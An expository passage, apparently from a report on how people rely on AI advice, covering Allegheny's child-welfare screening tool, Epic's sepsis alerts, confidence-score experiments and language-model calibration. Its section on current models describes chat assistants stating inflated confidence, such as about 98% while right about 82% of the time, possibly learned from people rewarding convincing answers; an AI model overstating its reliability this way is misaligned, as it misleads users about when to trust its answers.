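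Workers still paid some attention to the tool. After it was introduced, the share of cases they investigated stayed at around 45% overall, but it rose from 58% to 71% among families whose correct score called for a mandatory flag. This is puzzling, since the displayed score seemed to make little difference to how workers treated these families. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these families still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest that the tool may have led workers to pay more attention to family history in general, which would have affected decisions even when a particular score was wrong.

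The fault also affected some kinds of family more than others, and neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce it. They therefore couldn't work out which earlier families it would have affected, so they couldn't check how workers had treated similar cases before the tool arrived. Researchers can test the effect of giving workers a score in a field experiment, as *Better Together?* (2025) did, but it would be unethical to deliberately show workers wrong scores about real children.

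Even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child. The researchers know which investigations led the county to open a case, but they have no such outcome for families it didn't investigate, so they can't say how many children came to harm after workers dismissed a call. The study therefore measures how far decisions departed from a miscalculated score, not how often workers protected a child whom the tool would have failed.

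### Overrides since then

Cheng and colleagues examined a longer period, up to May 2018, and found that supervisors had overruled the tool for 21% of children with a mandatory flag. They also estimated that if the county had investigated every case with a score of 15 or more and no others, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points under the actual decisions and about 11 before the tool.

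The strongest argument against these overrides is that the tool predicted its target outcomes better than the workers did. Cheng and colleagues reply that workers had other aims, such as judging whether a child was in immediate danger. That is reasonable, but it makes it hard to tell whether a given override corrected an error or introduced one. A smaller racial gap also doesn't show whether workers investigated the right families.

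Researchers disagree about whether introducing the tool narrowed the gap. Fogliato and colleagues found no change, while Rittenhouse, in a paper accepted in May 2026, reports smaller disparities in investigations and removals from home.

Workers elsewhere also seem willing to disagree with such scores. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they rarely changed their minds and tended to explain the score away, for instance by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past. They did not object to algorithms in principle. Explaining away scores protects workers from bad ones, but it would let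 them dismiss good ones just as easily.

Allegheny County still uses the tool, according to the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. A second version, introduced in November 2018, dropped public benefits as an input and added birth records.

### A sepsis model that missed two cases in three

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so even a few hours' warning could be valuable.

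Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the sepsis model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model caught 33% of these cases (its sensitivity) and missed the other 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

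Even a correct alert has little value if the doctor has already begun treatment. In less than a year at one hospital system, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient. That is a lot of checking, but 183 patients is not a trivial number.

Epic replied that the analysis left out the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before they use the model. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company also said that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag many possible cases. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them at Michigan's threshold.

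Some of the disagreement is over what counts as sepsis, which matters because a model can score well under one definition and badly under another. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that Epic had relied on cases billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*).

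### Why most alerts for a rare condition are wrong

A much better model would still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 7% of patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 85% of the other patients (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients, 70 develop sepsis and the model flags 56 of them. It also flags 15% of the other 930, or about 140 patients. Only 56 of the roughly 196 alerts, or 29%, are correct.

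In general:

share of alerts that are correct = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

Here *p* is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. The same model gives very different results as *p* changes:

| Patients with the condition | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 30% | 70% |
| 7% | 29% |
| 3% | 14% |
| 1% | 5% |

Patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it, so a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than correct alerts, even if the system catches most sepsis cases. At a prevalence of 7%, specificity would have to rise from 85% to 94% for half the alerts to be correct.

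Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how useful a sepsis alert is. The model in the example classifies 85% of patients correctly, while a model that never raised an alert would classify 93% correctly but miss every case of sepsis. An alert that is correct 29% of the time is also much more informative than it sounds, because it raises a patient's chance of sepsis from 7% to 29%, compared with less than 2% for patients without an alert.

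### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The researchers tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, mostly in 2023–2025. To make the results comparable, they set each health system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

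| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Specificity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but at least 74% of its alerts were still false alarms. At the same sensitivity, 86% to 93% of the old version's alerts were false alarms. The effect of prevalence is clearest at MetroHealth, where the new version wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, yet four in five alerts were wrong.

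The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so one hospital can't safely copy another's setting. The researchers also had to exclude some sepsis cases, up to 30% at Michigan, because the patients fell ill within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The model can't score these patients reliably.

These figures count each visit once, but staff may see several alerts for the same patient. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, one alert in every 21 to 35 was followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

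Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar difference at three hospitals near Boston. Alerts were correct 14.5% of the time when counted once per hospital stay, but only about 4% of the time when counted score by score, or 24 false alarms for every true one. They used the version without local tuning, which probably made it less accurate. A clear advantage of their study is that staff never saw the model's alerts. In the four-system study, an alert could have prompted a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look better than it was.

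Hospitals often mute further alerts for a patient for several hours. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that the model became almost useless at telling which patients would develop sepsis. A likely reason is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and this silences the alert that would have come at the right time. (A later section discusses better ways of withholding advice to reduce its volume.)

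### When staff stop responding

Alert fatigue means that people respond less to alerts because they receive too many, especially false ones. Ignoring correct alerts is a form of underreliance.

The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tracked the number of alerts there and at 23 other hospitals. In the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

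The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct. They may have been, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But a nurse with more alerts and no more time has to skip some of them, even if they are all correct.

These researchers counted alerts but not responses, so their figures don't show how often nurses ignored the alerts. The two evaluations of the revised model don't report response rates either. The supervisors' 21% override rate in Allegheny measures behaviour directly, but the evidence for alert fatigue at Michigan consists of complaints, alert counts and the decision to switch the system off.

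Fatigue could make the alerts much less useful. In the example with 1,000 patients, the model correctly flags 56 of the 70 who have sepsis. If staff respond to half of all alerts and can't tell which are true, they act on 28 of those 56, and the system's effective sensitivity drops from 80% to 40%. If they respond to only 29% of alerts, to match the share that are correct, it drops to 23%. Staff may do better if they can recognise some false alarms, and they will also find some patients with sepsis without an alert.

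Feedback can make the problem worse. In this example, a nurse who ignores an alert is right 71% of the time, so experience seems to justify ignoring them. True alerts may not change the nurse's mind if they often concern patients whom doctors are already treating. As with the chat assistants, knowing the system's overall record doesn't help a nurse pick out the next true alert.

### Why the hotline and the ward differ

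Allegheny's workers had information that was largely independent of the score, but the original sepsis model got some of its information from its users. It used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already suspected an infection. An alert like this appears to confirm the doctor's opinion while adding little to it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study in which the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. The revised version seems better in this respect, since its performance fell only slightly when Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis.

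The time it takes to check the advice also matters. Allegheny's intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), but its staff would have to assess every call even without a score, and that assessment includes most of the work needed to check one. A sepsis alert interrupts a nurse or doctor who is busy with something else, and checking it may mean visiting the patient or ordering blood tests.

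Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how much good a correct alert does. If 12% of alerts are correct, staff check about eight patients for each case of sepsis, which seems reasonable for a condition that can kill within days. But if they check 38 patients for each one whose treatment would otherwise have been late, a busy ward might reasonably decide that its nurses should spend the time on other work.

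The two systems also differ in how easy their advice is to dismiss. In Allegheny, dismissing a mandatory flag requires a supervisor's approval and a written reason, and the only hint of overreliance came from families flagged by mistake. On a hospital ward, ignoring an alert may take no effort. If a hospital required a written reason for every dismissal, staff would probably dismiss fewer alerts. But with the original model at Michigan, they would have had to justify dismissing about seven false alarms for every true one.

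## Confidence scores beside an adviser that is often wrong

A nurse who knows that most sepsis alerts are false still can't tell which ones to ignore. To help, many AI systems attach a confidence score, such as "85%" or "low", to each piece of advice. If the score is high when the advice is right and low when it is wrong, people can use it to decide which advice to follow. Real scores are less reliable, and some experiments that found large benefits used scores far more informative than researchers have measured in real language models.

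### Calibration and discrimination

If an adviser's confidence is calibrated, answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

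ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose an adviser gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points.

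Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones. The adviser in the example has an AUROC of only 0.58.

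An adviser can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Each adviser in this table is right half the time:

| Scores | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% on every answer | 45 points | 0.5 |
| 99% on every right answer, 98% on every wrong one | about 49 points | 1 |
| 80% on half the answers (80% of them right), 20% on the rest (20% right) | 0 | 0.8 |

The adviser that always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help users decide which answers to reject. The score only shows the adviser's overall accuracy, so the best policy is still to follow every answer or none.

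The adviser with scores of 80% and 20% is more useful. Suppose the questions have several possible answers, and a person who is right 40% of the time follows the advice scored at 80% and otherwise relies on their own judgment. They will be right on 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% of the questions, which is more than either would get right alone.

That gain depends on which questions the person finds hard. If the person is right 60% of the time where the AI's score is high and 20% where it is low, their average is still 40%, but the combined result is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%, or 50%. They could do equally well by copying every answer the AI gives.

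Overconfidence that inflates every score but keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change the AUROC. People can in principle learn to correct for it, just as they could learn that 98% means "wrong" in the third row of the table, but they can't correct for scores that don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Scores that changed trust but not accuracy

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test in which 72 participants predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, they made 40 predictions and decided each time whether to keep their own answer or use the AI's. Half also saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar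 people.

The researchers checked that the scores matched the model's accuracy, and chose cases spread evenly between 50% and 100% confidence. On these cases the AI was right 75% of the time, and people working alone were right 65%.

The confidence scores affected when people deferred to the AI. Participants who saw them switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while participants who didn't see them switched about equally often whatever its confidence. The scores had the same effect when participants had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its prediction. But the final decisions were no more accurate with the scores than without them.

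Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people and the AI finding the same cases hard. When the AI's confidence was high, participants mostly agreed with it already, so showing the score could correct few mistakes. When its confidence was low, participants were also doing badly, so their own answers were not good substitutes for its advice.

Participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. There were only two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the AI disagreed, one of them was right, and at every level it was the AI in most cases. A low score correctly indicated that the AI might be wrong, but participants who kept their own answer because of it would usually have done better to switch.

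The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by training it without marital status, the most useful of the eight facts. This did not significantly change how much the scores helped, perhaps because the weaker model was almost as accurate as the full one. With nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest gain.

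### High, medium and low confidence

A more recent experiment, *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), found a large benefit. It gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In an earlier pilot study, people without help were right only about 26% of the time.

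The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence labels were "well-calibrated" and by 2 points when they were "miscalibrated". The paper concludes that designers should calibrate these labels.

The paper uses the word "calibrated" in an unusual way. It calls a single piece of advice calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, as on eight of the puzzles. It calls advice miscalibrated if it is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, as on seven. The advice on the other five had medium confidence. Calibration normally describes a whole set of answers, so a wrong answer given at 80% confidence is compatible with perfect calibration, because one in five such answers should be wrong.

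The experiment varied discrimination, which is how well the confidence labels separated right answers from wrong ones. On the eight "calibrated" puzzles, the labels separated them perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. On the seven "miscalibrated" puzzles, the labels were exactly backwards, for an AUROC of 0. The difference between 20 points and 2 therefore comes from comparing perfect information with perfectly misleading information, and it doesn't show how much people would gain if a developer reduced a real system's ECE.

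Fregosi and colleagues also measured two biases. For automation bias, they looked at cases where a participant started right and the AI was wrong, and compared how often participants gave up the right answer with how often they kept it. For conservatism bias, they looked at cases where a participant started wrong and the AI was right, and compared how often participants stayed wrong with how often they switched to the right answer. A value of 1 means the two outcomes were equally common.

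Automation bias was 0.14 for calibrated advice and 0.46 for miscalibrated advice, while conservatism bias was 0.54 and 6.29. If these values are simple odds, they convert to percentages:

| | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 65% | 41% | 14% |
| AI wrong, person right at first: gave up the right answer | 32% | 7% | 12% |

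The top row is the ratio that Schemmer and colleagues call relative AI reliance, and 100% minus the bottom row is relative self-reliance. The paper reports the biases by calibration and again by confidence level, but the figures are almost identical because they describe the same cases. For example, wrong advice with a high label counts as "miscalibrated" in one comparison and "high confidence" in the other. The main finding is that people followed advice with a high label much more often than advice with a low one.

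They did this although the labels were nearly useless overall. Every participant saw both kinds of puzzle mixed together, and only eight of the 15 high and low labels correctly indicated whether to trust the advice.

This adviser was wrong half the time, but it was almost twice as accurate as the people it advised. Copying all its answers would have raised their accuracy by about 24 points, more than they gained on the puzzles with perfect labels. Wrong advice could do little harm because participants were seldom right on their own, so the mistake that hurt their accuracy most was rejecting correct advice that had a low confidence label.

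The rates in the table can be used to estimate roughly how much the labels' discrimination between right and wrong advice mattered. If people are right 26% of the time alone and half the advice is right, their accuracy would rise by about 22 points with perfect labels. It would rise by about 20 points if every answer had a high label, assuming people kept responding to the label in the same way. For specialists who are right 80% of the time alone, a high label on every answer would instead lower accuracy by about 6 points.

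This may help explain why Vodrahalli and colleagues found that making an AI look more confident than it is can improve people's decisions, a result the paper cites as a partial contrast to its own. When the adviser is good and its users are weak at the task, exaggerated confidence can push them towards advice they should take anyway.

Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, each with the same advice and label. The "calibrated" puzzles were therefore different from the "miscalibrated" ones, and a difference in difficulty may explain some of the gap between 20 points and 2.

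### Whether people notice inflated scores

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied calibration in a sense closer to the usual one. Participants identified whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Without help, people were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right on 70% of the photos for every participant, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant.

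Participants first practised on ten photos, then rated the AI and classified 30 more. The 126 people in the first experiment got no feedback during practice. In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and also revealed whether each practice answer was right.

| AI's average confidence | Recognised the miscalibration: without help | Recognised it: with help | Gain in accuracy: without help | Gain: with help |
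|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (about right) | – | – | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, most people thought the confidence scores were about right even when they weren't, unsurprisingly, since they could only compare the AI's answers with their own. Even with feedback, nobody could reliably tell 70% accuracy from 80% after ten photos, so participants in the second experiment probably recognised the problem because the researchers had told them about it.

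Knowing about the miscalibration hardly improved their decisions. People warned about an overconfident AI accepted less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on the study's scale, although its accuracy had not changed and they only needed to read each confidence score as about 10 points lower.

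Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an overconfident machine as they would an arrogant colleague. A simpler possibility is that the warning was too vague to use. Its example described an AI that reported 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the one participants faced.

### Learning to correct a score

People can do better when they get feedback for longer. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right in 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was. They answered "correct" or "wrong" and immediately found out whether their judgement was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence score was the only useful clue.

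The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each:

| Group | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

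By the end, people with an overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as those in the standard group. People shown reversed scores had much more trouble. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of them were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% of people in the other groups.

To explain how people learned, Li and Steyvers use a formula based on log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4. Log-odds are the logarithm of that number. They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The formula is:

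log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right. The person's baseline trust, *b*, moves every judgment up or down, and *w* is how strongly the person responds to differences in the score. Someone who takes the scores at face value has a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1. After each trial, *b* and *w* change in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened.

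At the start, participants had an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69, so they read a score of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, *b* had fallen to −1.9, meaning they were more sceptical overall, and *w* had risen to about 2.8, meaning they responded more strongly to the score. They now read 50% as about a 13% chance and 90% as about a 99% chance.

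With reversed scores, *w* has to become negative. It fell to −2.15 among people who learned the pattern, but only to about zero among those who didn't. The second group was therefore no longer misled by high scores, but had stopped using the scores and so missed the information in them.

These conditions were unusually favourable. An ideal observer could have used the scores to judge the AI correctly 97% of the time, and participants got feedback after every trial, which users of chat assistants seldom do. They also had no opinion to weigh against the AI's. Li, Yang and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had ten practice photos and their own view of each one, which may be why they responded to miscalibration by distrusting the AI in general.

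### After a run of confident errors

An AI can also give reliable confidence scores for a while and then make several confident mistakes. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines how long the damage to trust lasts. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

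The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence scores were higher on its right answers than on most of its wrong ones. For one group, it answered questions 11 to 15 all wrong, with confidence between 70% and 100%. It then went back to normal for the remaining 45 questions.

After the five errors, this group bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw them. They also judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. Another group saw the AI give five right answers with very low confidence. Their bets fell less, but they earned only 4.2 cents per question afterwards, close to the 4.0 cents earned by the group that saw confident errors. The group that saw neither earned 5.2 cents.

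When the researchers varied the number of confident errors, a single one had no clear effect on bets. People who had seen five errors eventually recovered most of their ability to read the confidence scores. In the last 20 questions, they judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, compared with 92% for people who had seen none, but they still bet less (5.3 cents compared with 6.8).

Distrust also spread to other subjects. When the confident errors were all in maths questions, people bet less on trivia questions too, and confident errors in trivia also lowered bets on maths. The drop was larger for the subject with the errors.

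Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the lower bets as harm to the collaboration, and participants did earn less. But after seeing five confident errors in a row, participants had good reason to expect more, and they couldn't know that the researchers had planned no others. After a real malfunction, lasting caution might protect users from the next one. It becomes harmful if the developer has fixed the fault and users can't tell.

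### How informative the scores were

Language models usually answer in sentences, without a confidence score, but a developer can often calculate one from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these scores with users' impressions. It tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all since superseded, on questions chosen to cover a wide range of model confidence. The models answered 50–63% of these questions correctly.

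Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence scores separated them much better.

The table compares these results with the scores in the experiments above. The AUROC values in all but the last two rows are calculated from how the researchers generated or selected the scores.

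| Scores | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fregosi and colleagues, "calibrated" puzzles | 1 |
| Li and Steyvers, all groups except reversed | above 0.99 |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues, normal questions | 0.96 |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 0.72 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, models' internal scores | 0.75–0.78 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, users' estimates | 0.59–0.60 |

Fregosi's participants gained a lot and Li and Steyvers's participants learned quickly, but in both studies the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues' scores were about as informative as the models' internal ones, and they did not improve accuracy. Weak discrimination could explain this, but so could the experiment's small size or the fact that its participants had little knowledge that the AI lacked. Even so, the results of the first two studies probably overstate what a real score would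 achieve.

### Doubt in words

An AI can also express confidence in words. Steyvers and colleagues had the models rewrite their explanations to open with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their estimates accordingly. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal score, by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. People's estimates became better calibrated, and people became better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. However, the answers they gave with the AI's help did not become more accurate. When participants rejected the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Like the people in Zhang and colleagues'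 experiment, they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested various introductory phrases. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", though the last two phrases mean nearly the same thing. The exact numbers are uncertain, because every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. But a developer who picks such phrases by intuition could easily convey the wrong level of confidence.

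Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested expressions of doubt in a more realistic setting. They had 404 people answer difficult yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Some saw answers that expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…"), some saw impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but…"), and others saw no doubt.

First-person doubt made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't prove the two wordings work differently, since an effect can narrowly miss significance.

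The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers added doubt at random, to right and wrong answers alike. The doubt probably prompted people to check. Unlike Steyvers and colleagues' participants, they could look for the right answer by following links in the system's answers or consulting other sources. If checking explains the gain, random doubt might stop working once people saw it on most answers and learned that it was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

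### Highlighted words and reasoning steps

A long answer can mix well-supported claims with guesses. A single confidence score hides this difference, so some interfaces mark uncertainty on individual words or steps. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three displays in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. Each of the 192 participants answered eight medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, and half the model's answers were wrong.

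One display showed a bar with an uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, and gave each its own score. The most detailed display shaded individual words in red, with darker shades for words the model had assigned a lower probability. A control group saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web.

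| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Opened a link | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 56% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | no significant change | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 32% | 65% |
| Individual words | 89% | 57% | no significant change | 65% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, by about the same amount whether its answer was right or wrong. The catch rate with shading was 43%, compared with 48% in the control group, but the study found no significant difference in catch rate between the displays.

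Part of the problem may be that word probabilities don't measure truth. A model can assign a low probability to a word because several synonyms would fit equally well, and a high probability to a word in a fluent but false sentence. An answer with little dark shading may also look more reliable than it is.

Showing reasoning steps had a different drawback. People who saw them were less confident in their own answers, yet they opened fewer links and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. But the arguments and their scores came from the same model as the answer, so inspecting them is a poor substitute for checking an independent source.

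The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The scores for whole answers and steps were the model's own estimates, while those for words came from its internal probabilities. The displays also looked very different, since one was a bar, one a diagram and one coloured text. The researchers argue that in practice each level of detail requires its own method. That is a fair defence of the design, but the experiment still can't show which difference produced the results.

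### How well current models' scores track accuracy

Many chat assistants will give a percentage when asked how confident they are. Recent tests suggest that these numbers are often too high, though models vary a lot. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, gave confidence that was close to its accuracy on clean material and was mildly overconfident when relevant evidence was buried.

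Smaller and older models do much worse. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that correctly answered only 16–29% of a set of hard ten-option questions, and found that their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. A warning would be most useful for models like these.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise them. Two models scored better than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better. Several models scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated its true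 chance of being right.

Discrimination matters more to someone deciding whether to reject a particular answer, but the evidence on it is less encouraging. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a score of 95% was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right. The task, guessing the age of an answer's author, is unusual, and the same models may discriminate better on ordinary questions.

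The internal probabilities often contain information missing from the stated percentage. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong, but that a measure based on their internal probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better.

One possible cause is that developers train models to produce answers people prefer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people reward detailed and convincing explanations, so models learn to sound sure. They also suggest that after a model produces an answer, it tends to generate text that supports that answer.

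Developers could instead show users a score based on internal probabilities, or use it to decide which cases the system should answer, as a later section discusses. They would still need to test the score on the intended task. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that calibration may not carry over to specialised fields, and that people may trust a precise number too much even when it is right on average.

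With enough feedback, people could probably learn to read GPT-5.6-sol's 98% as 82%, as Li and Steyvers's participants did with their overconfident AI. But if nearly every answer has a score close to 98%, people still wouldn't know which 18 in every hundred to reject.

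## Explanations for right and wrong answers

When nearly every answer has a confidence score of 98%, people need another way to find the wrong ones, and the AI's reasons might help. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot answer claiming that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The answer added that Brazil has about 213 million people and the continent about 430 million. Even a reader who knew neither figure beforehand could use them to see that the answer is wrong, because Brazil's share is only about half.

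On a rival account, people may take a fluent, detailed explanation as a sign that the adviser knows the subject, and accept the answer without examining the reasons.

An experiment can tell these accounts apart by measuring reactions to right and wrong answers separately. With explanations, people should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones if they use the explanations to check answers, but more of both if they treat explanations as a sign of the AI's competence.

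### More agreement with right and wrong advice

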